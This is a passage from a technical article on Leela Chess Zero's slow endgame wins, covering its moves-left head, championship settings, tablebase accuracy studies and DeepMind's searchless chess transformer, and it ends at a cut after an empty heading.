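Other users blamed the search. A programmer named Dan pointed to the averaging in standard MCTS, which can hide a short mate. In the thread with Laskos's results, Milos made the same argument about tablebase values. chrisw replied that the program could pass a proven win up the tree without averaging it. A position is won if at least one move wins by force, and lost if every move loses by force. Another participant, megamau (2018), said the developers were already working on this under the name "certainty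 propagation".

Such a rule can't by itself choose among several tablebase wins, because all are proven and none is marked as nearer to mate. It also doesn't help when the search hasn't found the mate, as seems to have happened in OliverBr's game. At move 128 Stockfish found a mate in seven, while Leela, after searching for eight seconds, still gave an ordinary score of +66. Its score jumped to +128 only at move 186, with mate a few moves away. More search would probably have shortened the game at both points, but it would not have resolved what Leela should do with its knight at move 56.

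The slow win and the draw in April 2018 came before Leela could read tablebases, so tablebases can't be the original cause. It also seems unlikely that the networks had never seen how games end. That could happen if most training games stopped when one side resigned, but Ellis put the share of early games that ended in checkmate at more than 85%. Even with that many examples, the networks did not learn to reach mate quickly.

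In the same thread as OliverBr, a user called carldaman recalled that the MCTS version of Komodo, a commercial engine, also "trolls the endgames", and that its developers had blamed MCTS together with Syzygy tables. Komodo's evaluation was hand-written at that time, so if he remembered correctly, an engine can shuffle without a neural network or self-play training, which points towards the search and the tables. But he was reporting from memory what others had said, and he gave no version number or game. Komodo's search, like Leela's, aimed at the best expected result, so the comparison can't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of an objective that ignores the length of the game.

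That objective explains the most cases, including slow wins with and without tablebases, the sacrifices in version 0.17 and the late burst of good play before the fifty-move limit. Averaging and shallow search determine how near a mate has to be before Leela plays it. The missed mates in one are at least partly a separate problem, because those networks were weak and got other simple tactics wrong too.

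### Whether a slow win is a fault

In *Missing Mates*, jkiliani argued that the endgame weakness was "completely subjective" unless Leela gave away a won position. A win scores one point however long it takes. He also thought that rewarding speed in training would probably make the engine weaker. Joules Kin agreed, arguing that if a fast plan wins 90% of the time and a slow one wins 99%, Leela is right to choose the slow one.

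Michel Van den Bergh replied that two claims were being confused. It was a fact that Leela often took many more moves than necessary, but whether this mattered was a matter of opinion. A user called renouve gave a practical reason to care, noting that extra moves can lose a game on time. Beutelwolf argued that shorter wins are safer because an estimate is less reliable when more of the game remains, and that preferring them might even speed up learning because the network would learn more from each game.

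Tournament results give jkiliani's side some support. In April 2020, Leela version 0.24, with a T60 network, beat Stockfish 52½–47½ in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Its endgame habits did not stop it from winning a hundred-game match against the strongest conventional engine. Laskos's tests support the opposing view for weaker opponents, because Leela drew games against them that it probably should have won.

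Nobody in these threads knew how often Leela shuffled, because users posted the games that annoyed or amused them and didn't count the won games it finished normally. The hardware ranged from OliverBr's single graphics card to the four much more powerful ones that Leela used in the chess.com tournament, so the same version could search far more positions in one report than in another. Albert Silver wrote in *Leela Chess Zero: AlphaZero for the PC*, an April 2018 article for the news site ChessBase, that Leela played the endgame "impressively well", but Beutelwolf watched it draw with three extra pieces that same month.

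When an opponent resigns, the game record can't show whether the engine would have shuffled later. Joules Kin suspected that AlphaZero's published wins looked clean only because Stockfish had resigned before the endgame became strange. In a game that OliverBr posted later in May 2020, Komodo 11 resigned against Leela on move 55, so no one can tell how many more moves Leela would have needed to win.

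The developers eventually decided shuffling was worth fixing. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, Leela Chess Zero's announcement of 2 May 2020, lists finding a shorter route to the win as the first intended use of the new moves-left head. OliverBr still used the previous version for his 192-move game six days later.

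## Leela's moves-left head and the evidence that it works

Leela 0.25, released in May 2020, introduced the moves-left head. When several winning moves have almost the same value, the search can use the head's prediction to prefer the one that should end the game sooner.

The developers had already tried two simpler changes. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists an option called short-sightedness that treated longer lines as more drawish, much as discounting does. Another, LogitQ, changed how the search chose between branches. Judging by its name, it compared the network's raw scores, as Yuri Pavlovich had proposed in 2018. The developers removed both in version 0.26 because they had found no reliable use for them.

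Leela Chess Zero listed four possible uses for the moves-left head:

- The search could take a shorter route to a win, which the developers hoped would reduce shuffling.
- The same preference could operate in the games Leela plays against itself for training, so that later networks would learn to avoid shuffling.
- Leela could divide its thinking time better, since a player who expects 20 more moves can spend longer on each than one who expects 80.
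- The program could show the prediction to its users. An option in version 0.26 does this.

At first the head had no effect on anyone's games, because the project was only starting to train networks that had it.

### What the head learns

After a training game ends, the program can count how many plies were left at each position. If the game lasted 140 plies, the position after ply 100 gets a target of 40, and training adjusts the network so that its prediction for that position moves closer to 40. Version 0.25 began to store these counts with the training data.

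Similar positions lead to games of different lengths, so the network can only learn a typical length. Which length it learns depends on how training penalises errors. Suppose three games continue from similar positions for another 20, 30 and 100 plies. The best prediction is the average, 50, if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median, 30, if it grows in proportion to the error. A few games with a lot of shuffling can therefore raise the prediction considerably under the squared penalty but hardly at all under the proportional one.

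Haque and colleagues describe the output as the number of plies remaining in the current game. This number can be far from the depth to mate (DTM). If OliverBr's 2020 game had been a training game, the target for the first position of its rook ending would have been 97, although the DTM there is at most 31.

Haque and colleagues explain that Leela's T networks learn from their own games, while its stronger J networks learn from records of games that T networks played. The moves-left head of a J network therefore predicts how many more moves a T network would take to finish the game.

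### How the prediction affects the search

When the search reaches a new position, the network now also predicts how many plies are left in the game. The search averages these predictions up the tree, as it does with values, adding one ply for each step. For example, if a position two plies below the root has a predicted 40 plies left, it counts as 42 in the root's average.

If the search finds a checkmate, an exact game length replaces the prediction, but the averages for the positions leading to it still include earlier predictions. According to NewReleases' *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.26.0-rc1*, version 0.26 corrects these averages once the search proves a position's result, as if that result had been available from the start. This makes the length estimates accurate sooner.

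With the head, the search goes down the tree by taking the move with the highest Q + U + B, instead of Q + U. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes in words how the program calculates B, the moves-left bonus. As a formula, the description comes to:

B = s × clip(slope × (M − M′)) × (k₀ + k₁|Q| + k₂Q²)

M and M′ are the predicted numbers of plies left before and after the move, so M − M′ is how much the move shortens the game. "Clip" means that the program limits the product to a maximum size in either direction. The sign s is +1 if the player to move is winning and −1 if that player is losing, and |Q| is the absolute value of Q. The formula uses the current position's Q, so the last factor is the same for every move from that position.

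The manual lists six settings, with defaults rounded to two decimals:

| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| MovesLeftSlope | The slope, or how much Q one ply is worth | 0.00 |
| MovesLeftMaxEffect | The maximum at which "clip" cuts off | 0.03 |
| MovesLeftThreshold | The size Q must exceed before the bonus applies | 0.80 |
| MovesLeftConstantFactor | k₀ | 0.00 |
| MovesLeftScaledFactor | k₁ | 1.65 |
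| MovesLeftQuadraticFactor | k₂ | −0.65 |

The slope is a small nonzero number that rounds to 0.00, since a slope of exactly zero would switch the bonus off. In its three most recent championship finals on record, up to 2024, Leela used a slope of 0.0027, which also rounds to 0.00. The examples below use that figure.

The last factor in the formula equals 1 when Q is 1 or −1, because 1.65 − 0.65 = 1. It is still almost 1 when Q is 0.99, so the examples leave it out. The bonus is smaller near the threshold. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, the developers smoothed the transition in version 0.30, so the bonus no longer appears at nearly full size as soon as Q passes 0.8.

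The sign s also makes the bonus favour moves that prolong the game at positions in the tree where the opponent is to move and losing. The search therefore spends more visits on these moves, and its averages depend less on replies that would let Leela win quickly.

### Two moves with nearly the same value

Suppose Leela is winning, expects the game to last another 60 plies, and has three reasonable moves:

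| Move | Policy | Q | Plies left after the move | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King move | 0.5 | 0.990 | 63 | −0.008 |
| Rook move | 0.3 | 0.988 | 49 | +0.030 |
| Pawn move | 0.2 | 0.990 | 63 | −0.008 |

The rook move shortens the game by 11 plies, so its bonus is 11 × 0.0027, or just under 0.030. The king move lengthens it by 3 plies and gets a small penalty. The rook move's Q is 0.002 lower than the king move's, but its Q + B is 0.036 higher.

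The policy still favours the king move. With the same probabilities and exploration constant as in the earlier example, the rook move needs a lead of about 0.034 to overtake the king move within 800 visits. It only just does so, with about 340 visits to the king move's 330. In a search of 8,000 visits, the rook move gets about 5,280 and the king move about 1,950. Without the bonus, the king move would get the most visits in both searches.

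Unless the maximum applies, the predicted length of the current position adds the same amount to every move's bonus, so only the 14-ply difference between the two predictions affects this comparison. If the head's errors are as large as the differences between moves, the bonus will often favour the wrong move.

More search makes the bonus more effective, because the lead a move needs shrinks while the bonus stays the same size. At 80,000 visits, the required lead corresponds to little more than one ply. A user with a slow computer may therefore see Leela shuffle in a position where the same network and settings would make progress on tournament hardware.

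### When the faster move is riskier

The slope sets how much Q Leela will give up to end the game sooner. At 0.0027 per ply, ending the game one full move sooner is worth 0.0054 of Q. If mistakes turn wins into draws, this slope is right for an engine that makes such a mistake about once in 185 moves. A more reliable engine should give up less Q for each move saved.

The maximum effect limits how much winning chance Leela will give up for a faster win. Suppose Leela expects the game to last 60 plies and can choose between a safe move with a Q of 0.99 that leaves 59 plies and a fast move with a Q of 0.90 that leaves only 9. If every failure to win is a draw, the safe move wins 99% of the time and the fast one 90%.

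Without a maximum, the fast move would get a bonus of 51 × 0.0027, or 0.138. Its total would be 1.038, higher than the safe move's 0.993, so Leela would choose it and finish sooner but draw nine more games per hundred. With the maximum at 0.03, the fast move's total is 0.93, well below the safe move's.

The bonus reaches its maximum once a move shortens the game by about 11 plies. Since it can also be negative, the bonuses of two moves can differ by at most 0.06, so the bonus can't outweigh a difference in Q larger than that. A Q difference of 0.06 equals six extra draws, or three extra losses, per hundred games that Leela would otherwise win.

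Leela used much looser limits in season 18 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), its first championship final with the head. According to Leela Chess Zero's record of its TCEC settings, the maximum was 0.2 and the slope was 0.007. With those settings, the fast move in the example would total about 1.10 and the safe move about 1.00, so Leela would choose the fast move despite its risk.

The threshold in that final was 0, so the bonus applied even in positions that were far from won, although the program multiplied it by |Q|. With a Q of 0.1, a move that shortened the game by 20 plies got a bonus of 0.014, enough to make up for losing a seventh of Leela's advantage. On TalkChess, the user yurikvelo guessed from the developers' announcement that the head would favour exchanges and simple positions, which tend to produce shorter games. The current threshold of 0.8 limits any such tendency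 to positions that one side is already very likely to win.

### Teaching the policy through self-play

The developers' second proposed use, in training games, could remove the need for the bonus. Training adjusts Leela's policy to match the share of search visits each move received. If the bonus shifts visits towards moves that win faster, the next network's policy will favour such moves from the start of a search.

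In the three-move example, the search gave the rook move about 42% of 800 visits. A network trained on this search would raise the move's policy probability from 0.3 to about 0.42, slightly above the king move's 0.41. If the next round of training games used the same bonus, the rook move would get about 55% of the visits. By then a search with no bonus would choose it too, because visits follow the policy when values are nearly equal. A real network would change more slowly, since it learns from millions of positions and seldom trains on the same one twice.

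This would also help Leela when it plays without search, where the bonus has no effect. Version 0.32 has one mode that plays the policy's top move and another that plays the move with the best value, according to Ecosyste.ms. Neither mode uses the predicted game length, so a network can avoid shuffling in them only if training has made its policy or values favour moves that make progress.

The drawback is that the policy would also learn mistaken preferences. If the head underestimates the length of the game after certain careless moves, the bonus leads the search to visit them more often, and the policy learns to propose them. The value output corrects this only if those moves lose enough training games to lower their Q. The release notes up to version 0.32 do not report any test of the self-play route or mention whether the project's regular training games used the bonus.

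### What a prediction of game length misses

The predicted length resembles a progress measure, but even exact predictions would satisfy only one of a progress measure's two conditions. Suppose the head gave the true average number of plies left when Leela plays itself. With White to move, this number is one more than its average after the moves Leela might choose, so at least one of those moves must lower it. With Black to move, a reply that is better than Leela's usual ones can raise it, and an opponent who keeps finding such replies could prevent it from falling.

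The training games may also fail to show the difference between progress and shuffling. If Leela always shuffled in the rook ending until the fifty-move limit was near, then gave mate on ply 97, the correct prediction would be 97 minus the fifty-move counter, wherever the pieces stood. Every winning move would shorten the game by one ply, so all of them would get the same bonus. The head can identify faster wins only if the training games include enough of them to show that some positions lead to mate sooner than others.

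Real training games vary more than this, so the head should usually predict fewer remaining moves for positions close to mate. If using the bonus in self-play shortens the training games, the next network trains on clearer examples, and its predictions should separate good moves from aimless ones more sharply.

The head predicts how soon the game will end, whatever the result. A position in which Leela often allows a quick repetition can therefore have a low predicted length, like a position near mate. Leela depends on its value output to tell the two apart. If a move makes a draw much more likely, its Q falls by far more than the 0.03 the bonus can add, but if the risk of a draw rises only slightly, the bonus could outweigh the fall in Q.

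The meaning of a moves-left prediction also depends on how games end. Yurikvelo pointed out that the distance to mate is very different from the distance to the point where an organiser ends a game as clearly decided. The same applies to training games that end by resignation. If the program counts plies up to the resignation, a low prediction means that one side is close to resigning. That may happen long before mate, so the prediction gives no guidance on how to finish the game.

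Leela has a separate setting, SyzygyFastPlay, for endings covered by its tablebases. It restricts Leela to the winning moves with the shortest DTZ, which does not guarantee the fastest win, according to the manual. The setting is off by default, so Leela normally relies on its search and the moves-left bonus to choose among the winning moves in these endings too.

### Settings since 2020

Even after the first networks with the head arrived, most users did not get the bonus. Version 0.26 came with such a network, but the bonus had a default Q threshold of 1.0. Q can't exceed 1, so the bonus never applied unless the user changed the setting, according to NewReleases.

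Version 0.28 introduced new defaults in August 2021, according to Bandihole in the TalkChess thread *Lc0.28 released*, which reproduces the release notes. Version 0.30 raised the default threshold from 0 to 0.8 in 2023. Because the old default was 0, the developers must have already switched the bonus on for everyone, most likely in 0.28.

The team chose its own settings in the championship. These are the ones it used in the finals, all against Stockfish. "Default" means the team listed no special value.

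| Season | Leela version | Maximum effect | Threshold | Slope | Leela's points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.24 | no head | no head | no head | 52.5 |
| 18 | 0.25.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.007 | 46.5 |
| 19 | 0.26.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.004 | 45.5 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.004 | 47 |
| 21 | 0.28 | 0.02 | default | 0.002 | 44 |
| 23 | 0.30 | default | default | default | 41.5 |
| 24 | 0.30 | default | 0.8 | 0.0027 | 48 |
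| 25 | 0.31 | default | 0.8 | 0.0027 | 48 |
| 26 | 0.31 | default | 0.8 | 0.0027 | 43 |

(In season 22 Leela finished third in the top division and missed the final.)

The team seems to have been unsure how strong the bonus should be. In the earlier rounds of season 19 it used a slope of 0.0004 and a threshold of 0.862976, then made the slope ten times steeper and lowered the threshold to 0 for the final. In season 21 it instead weakened the bonus before the final, cutting the maximum from 0.1 to 0.02 and the slope from 0.0088 to 0.002. The team gives no reasons for these changes. Over the years the maximum fell from 0.2 to about 0.03, so the current bonus can do much less to make Leela prefer a risky move.

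The head remains part of the program. The networks in the finals of seasons 24 to 26 used newer designs called BT2, BT3 and BT4, and the team still set a slope and a threshold for them. The developers were still maintaining the head after version 0.32, since NewReleases' *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1* includes a fix to the last step of the moves-left calculation in one of the program's backends, which run the network on different hardware.

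### Evidence that it works

The clearest favourable report comes from Brian Richardson, an experienced Leela user, in the September 2021 TalkChess thread *Lc0 Game Length*. When Hamster asked whether Leela could predict how long a game would last, Richardson replied that it could. He said the moves-left head did not appear to make Leela stronger but tended to reduce the "trolling" it was known for in endgames. He gave no games or figures.

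His two observations are compatible. If Leela was already winning nearly all its won positions, only slowly, winning them faster would hardly change its results. Suppose shuffling had turned one in every fifty of Leela's wins into a draw. In the season 18 final, where it won 16 games, fixing this completely would have added about a sixth of a point to its score, which is far too little to detect in a match of a hundred games.

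For the same reason, we can learn little about the head from the championship scores. Leela scored 52.5 points without it in season 17 and 46.5 with it in season 18, a drop of 43 Elo points. But the margins of error in the two finals were 38 and 43 Elo points, so the drop could easily be chance. The hardware, Leela's network and the version of Stockfish had also changed between the seasons.

A comparison of game lengths would be more sensitive, since every won game provides a measurement, but it would have to isolate the head's effect from those of other changes. Version 0.25 also made Leela prefer shorter mates once its search had proved them. Version 0.26.2 began to count a position that occurs twice within the search as a draw, which discourages shuffling even when the bonus is off. Someone who moved from version 0.24 to 0.28 and saw less shuffling could not have known which change was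 responsible. Richardson doesn't say which versions he compared.

It would be easy to run a proper test comparing games with and without the bonus. Setting the maximum effect to zero switches the bonus off and leaves the network, the search and the tablebases unchanged. Neither the release notes nor these forum threads include such a comparison of game lengths or results.

In March 2021, five months before version 0.28, Smith (2021) urged Leela's developers to borrow methods that had made the Go program KataGo learn much faster. Another participant in the discussion-group thread, *KataGo*, replied that the moves-left head could be seen as one of those methods, but that Leela lacked the measurements and experiments to determine whether it had helped.

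Smith replied that a network learns faster if it has to predict more than the result of the game, because each game then provides more information. He saw the moves-left head as a step in that direction. On this view, the head could improve Leela's values and policy even if the search ignored its predictions. A participant called Deep Blender agreed that extra prediction targets can speed up learning but warned that they can also harm the network, and that nobody can predict which will happen.

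Smith's estimate that learning speed grows in proportion to the information in the targets is too optimistic for this head. All the positions in a game share the same ending, so their moves-left targets count down to it (60, 59, 58...), and the head adds only about one new number per game. Testing whether that number helps the network learn would require training two networks on the same games, one with the head and one without. Switching off the moves-left bonus in a finished network would not test this, because training would already have produced any benefit to its values and policy.

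The developers' decisions are indirect evidence that the moves-left head works. They removed short-sightedness and LogitQ because neither had a use, but they kept the moves-left head, turned its bonus on by default and continued to adjust it for years. They presumably found it useful, or at least harmless at the current settings. Richardson's report also suggests that it works, but neither the report nor the developers' decisions show how much shorter Leela's wins became or how many draws the head prevented.

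## Measurements of neural engines against solved endgames

Researchers at the University of Alberta used endgame tablebases to check Leela's moves in more than 20 million positions. They found very few mistakes when Leela was allowed to search. But they counted every move that kept the win as correct, so their results measure how safely Leela plays these endings and give almost no information about how quickly it wins them.

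### Leela's mistakes in 2021

Haque and colleagues tested Leela 0.27 against the Gaviota tablebases, which store the depth to mate (DTM). After removing mirror images and other duplicates, they had 54,031 positions with three pieces and about 20.6 million with four. Leela chose one move in each position. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

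The study compared two networks from Leela's T60 series, which forum users had said threw away wins. The weak network had received only 60 updates since its random start and had a self-play rating of 1717. The strong one, rated 3062, was the best of the series up to May 2021. Each network played first using only its policy, without search, and then with searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. Leela uses 800 visits in its training games.

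Haque and colleagues later added a five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. Its tablebase has about 122 million distinct legal positions, so they took a random 1% and kept the 830,716 won or drawn positions in which at least one legal move would change the result. These are the shares of positions in which Leela made a mistake:

| Network and pieces | Bare policy | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
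|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, four pieces | 10.0% | 0.83% | 0.56% | 0.39% |
| Strong, four pieces | 0.23% | 0.0035% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
| Strong, five pieces | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.052% | 0.028% |

Both training and search helped enormously. The strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the weak one with 1,600 visits. Its mistakes in each three- and four-piece ending were:

| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Bare policy | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
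|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v bare king | 8,596 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v bare king | 20,743 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v bare king | 24,692 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
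| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |

Pawn against pawn was the hardest four-piece ending at every budget, and queen and rook against queen was harder still. The mistake counts combine won and drawn positions. The authors also published separate error rates for each, but some conflict with the counts. For pawn against rook at 400 visits, the published rate for won positions implies thousands of mistakes, but the total count was 196.

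To see which distances were hardest, they sorted positions by "decision depth", which is the DTM for a won position and the longest DTM that a losing move could lead to for a drawn one. The bare policy made the most mistakes at depths with few positions, including some very close to mate. They used the number of tablebase positions at each depth as a stand-in for how often such positions appeared in training, but did not count the training positions themselves.

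Search corrected most of the shallow mistakes, but not all of them. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that even a small search removes every mistake at depths below 35, but they also show a queen ending with a depth of 23 in which Leela throws away the win after 400 visits. In a few positions, they found that search made the choice of move worse. In one five-piece position with a DTM of 43, the bare policy picked a winning rook move. The search dropped it after 36 visits in favour of a move that only draws, and didn't settle on a winning move again until 80,187 visits.

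### Leela and Stockfish in 2023

Two years later, Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Leela 0.29 with Stockfish 15.1 in 17 endings of three to five pieces, again taking 1% of the five-piece positions. They used the Syzygy tablebases and the same definition of a mistake, on about 18.4 million positions in all. This is how often each engine spoiled a won position without search:

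| Ending (each side also has a king) | Won positions | Leela | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v bare king | 18,081 | 0.96% | 0.1% |
| Rook v bare king | 21,959 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Rook v rook | 784,918 | 0.23% | 1.63% |
| Rook v pawn | 1,110,806 | 1.17% | 3.56% |
| Queen and rook v pawn | 931,942 | 1.14% | 0.26% |
| Bishop and knight v pawn | 1,208,553 | 3.36% | 4.34% |
| All 15 endings with won positions | 12,424,122 | 1.32% | 1.47% |

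In drawn positions, Leela made mistakes 1.07% of the time and Stockfish 1.67%. Among these positions, both engines had their highest error rates in queen against rook, at 4.6% for Leela and 9.6% for Stockfish.

Sadmine and colleagues tested the engines with a 400-node search only on the types of position where they had differed most: won positions in rook against rook, drawn positions in queen against rook, and both kinds in rook against pawn. Both engines made far fewer mistakes with search, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. The paper shows these results only in a bar chart.

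The comparison is hard to interpret for both engines. Stockfish has no policy output, and the authors do not explain how they obtained a move from its evaluation network alone. They also set both engines to an Elo rating of 2850, which they call the highest available for Stockfish. If they used Stockfish's strength limiter, it may have caused some of the mistakes, since it makes the program play weaker moves at reduced levels.

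The authors do not name the Leela network they tested. Its policy alone spoiled 173 wins with queen against bare king, where the strong network of 2021 had spoiled none, and it made mistakes about six times as often in queen against queen. The authors probably chose a weaker network or different settings, so these results do not show that Leela got worse in two years.

Both studies predate Leela's move to the BT networks, and nobody appears to have published a tablebase test of those networks in 2025 or 2026.

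### What the mistake count leaves out

All 49 moves that Leela needed in the rook ending of OliverBr's game were correct by the Alberta definition. The strong network could therefore have played just as aimlessly and still earned its perfect score in that ending.

DTM can show a lack of progress that such a score does not. Suppose White is to move in a won position with a DTM of 25 plies. The best move leaves 24, and Black's best reply leaves 23. A slower winning move leaves 26, 28 or more, because the DTM is always even when White is winning and Black is to move. White's loss on a move is the difference from the best move, so it is 0, 2, 4 or more plies. If White loses 2 plies, Black's best reply brings the DTM back to 25, and White has made no progress.

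Now let White play ten winning moves against best defence, with these DTMs before each move:

25, 23, 25, 23, 27, 25, 23, 25, 27, 25

After Black's tenth reply the DTM is 25 again. White made no mistakes, and five of the ten moves were the fastest available, but the other five lost a total of 20 plies. That averages 2 plies per move over the ten moves, which cancels all progress. Five such stretches make fifty moves, and Black can claim a draw. A researcher who sets the fifty-move counter to zero before grading each position, as Sadmine and colleagues did, would find no mistake in any of the fifty moves.

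Neither study measured DTM loss or played positions out to the end. Haque and colleagues had the DTM of every position in their database, so they could have measured DTM loss with little more than a lookup after each move. They list it as future work and ask how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule. The 2024 slides mention winning in the fewest moves as a possible measure that the group did not use. The Syzygy tables used in 2023 do not contain DTM. Sadmine and colleagues calculated how many centipawns the engines lost, but only in positions where one of the engines had made a mistake.

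The choice of positions also hides shuffling. Haque and colleagues write that they kept only positions whose legal moves lead to at least two different results. That rule would exclude the earlier example with a rook on a4, where all 19 moves win and White has the most freedom to shuffle. They may not have applied the rule to the rook ending, because their 24,692 positions are nearly all of the 24,755 won and drawn positions that Sadmine and colleagues counted there. But even if they included the example, Leela could not have got it wrong. Testing single positions also can't produce a threefold repetition.

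The 2021 results also don't measure the effect of the moves-left bonus. The tests used the default values for all but two of Leela's settings, and the bonus was probably still off by default in version 0.27.

These measured error rates can be used in the earlier calculation of how extra moves increase the risk of spoiling a win. In the won positions of the five-piece sample, the bare policy spoiled 1.14% and the 1,600-visit search 0.011%. If those rates applied to every move of a game, fifty aimless moves would spoil about 44% of the wins without search but only about 0.5% with it. The positions in Leela's own games would not be a random sample, so the real figures may be quite different.

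### A network that keeps the win and seldom mates

A network can score almost perfectly on safety and still fail to win. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write every weight of a chess network from the rules, without any training. The network plays king and queen against king without search. In all 144,508 legal positions with White to move, it never stalemated Black or let Black take the queen when it could avoid doing so. White has no other way to spoil this ending, so the network would have had a mistake rate of zero in the Alberta tests.

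The network then played 3,000 games against a defender who always chose the reply that was worst for the network. It gave mate in 9.13% of them. The other games all reached the limit of 30 moves, three times as many as the ending ever requires. Garrido Merchán also found that the network's move lowered the DTM in 39.06% of positions. White can never lower it by more than one ply, so the network found a fastest move in these positions. As in the ten-move example, finding the fastest move fairly often does not guarantee progress towards mate.

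The network for king and rook against king gave checkmate in only 0.57% of games and lost the rook for nothing in 58.5%. A table of only wins and draws would make it look much like the other network, which plays safely but without a plan.

These networks were not trained, so their results can't be used to estimate how often Leela shuffles its pieces without making progress. They do show that a network can preserve nearly every win while converting almost none.

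### Playing the positions out

Researchers have tested this directly on a small scale by starting from won tablebase positions and letting the engine play until the game ends. Haque and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Lassabe and others that built a program by genetic programming, a method that evolves programs by selection. The program won all 17 rook endings it played against a perfect defender, taking 11 moves on average when 9 would have been enough. The Alberta group itself played out 120 won endgames in Go between the engine KataGo and an exact solver. KataGo won 109 and lost the other 11 through its own mistakes.

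In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had language models attack from 119 won Chinese chess positions against a strong engine. They counted a repetition or reaching the 40-ply limit as a failure. With the board in view, the models began with the reference move in 26.1% of attempts but won only 13.9% of those. Shuffling explains little of this gap between finding a good first move and winning. Most failures were blunders, and the attacker ended up checkmated or stalemated in about 73% of all attempts in this condition.

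For Leela, Kai Laskos's 2018 match from won six-piece positions came nearest to such a test, but it left the causes of the draws unknown. A proper version would need some care in the set-up:

- The starting positions should cover easy and hard endings and a wide range of DTMs. Syzygy's grades can exclude cursed wins.
- Leela should play without tablebases and receive the whole game so far, not just a FEN.
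- The defender should choose the reply with the longest DTM and, among equals, one that repeats a position. It should claim every draw it can. Neither side should resign.
- The same positions should be played with several search budgets, and with the moves-left bonus on and off.

How often a network delivers mate depends heavily on how well the defender plays. In work by Garrido Merchán, a second language model built its own rook network, which mated a randomly moving king in 41.5% of 200 games and a perfect defender in 1%.

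For each game, the tester would record whether Leela won, how many moves it took beyond the minimum, and how much it lost per move in distance to mate (DTM). The tester would also record why each draw happened. If one of Leela's moves changed the tablebase result, the cause was a mistake. Otherwise, it was repetition or the fifty-move rule. For fifty-move draws, the tester can find the move after which too few plies remained to give mate.

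Such a test would take less time than the ones the Alberta group has already run. If 2% of games end without a win and a remedy halves that rate, about 2,300 games with the remedy and 2,300 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In an ending without captures or pawn moves, 2,300 games take at most 115,000 searches. Haque and colleagues needed 30 days for the two million queen-against-queen positions, so at the same speed each set of games would take less than two days.

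## DeepMind's report on its searchless transformer

Nobody appears to have published such a test of DeepMind's searchless transformer either, but Ruoss and colleagues, who built it, described how it fails to win. Their paper, first released in February 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* and then revised and retitled in October, calls the failure "indecisiveness in the face of overwhelming victory". Readers can trace the cause step by step from its account of the training data.

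### From games to win percentages

The training data came from 10 million Lichess games, mostly between humans of very mixed strength. The games contained about 530 million different positions. The team used Stockfish to score every legal move in each position, at 50 milliseconds per move, which produced 15.3 billion action-values. Running these calculations one at a time would have taken about 8,680 days.

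Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on these values, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The input is a FEN, padded to a fixed length of 77 characters, followed by one symbol for the move. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, and the network outputs an estimated probability that Stockfish's value falls into each one.

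To score a move, the program averages the bins, weighting each by its probability. If the network gives 80% to the top bin and 20% to the bin below it, and each bin counts as its midpoint, the move scores 99.45%. In the February tests, the largest network solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles and chose the same move as Stockfish in 69.4% of test positions.

### Where the distance to mate disappears

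Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced mate 100%, so the training data did not show how many moves away the mate was. A network that learned the data perfectly would still give a mate in one and a mate in ten the same score.

The bins also hide the differences between large advantages. The top bin starts at 127/128, or 99.22%. Turning the win-percentage formula around gives the centipawn score at that point:

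centipawns = ln(0.9922 / 0.0078) / 0.00368208 = ln(127) / 0.00368208 ≈ 1,316

A lead of about 13.2 pawns is therefore enough to reach the top bin. The same calculation for some of the other bins shows how uneven the scale is:

| Bin | Win percentage | Stockfish's evaluation in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the middle | 50% to 50.78% | 0 to +0.08 |
| Third from the top | 97.66% to 98.44% | +10.1 to +11.3 |
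| Second from the top | 98.44% to 99.22% | +11.3 to +13.2 |
| Top | 99.22% to 100% | +13.2 or more, and every forced mate |

In an even position, the network has to distinguish evaluations a tenth of a pawn apart, but once a player is a queen and a rook ahead, winning another queen may not change the training label.

More bins would help very little. Each doubling raises the start of the top bin by about 1.9 pawns, so with 256 bins it would begin at about +15. Ruoss and colleagues tried between 16 and 256 bins with a small network, and puzzle accuracy stayed between 83.0% and 84.4%. They also trained a network to predict the percentage without bins. Such a network can learn that +20 is better than +15, but it can't learn to prefer a shorter mate, because shorter and longer mates are both labeled exactly 100%.

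DeepMind also tried two other training targets. A state-value network predicts the value of a position, and the program plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. A behavioural-cloning network predicts Stockfish's best move. This second target doesn't preserve Stockfish's preference for quick mates, because the paper defines the best move as the one with the highest win percentage. Two mates therefore tie here as well, and which one became the label may depend only on the order in which the program compared them.

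### What smoothed labels can preserve

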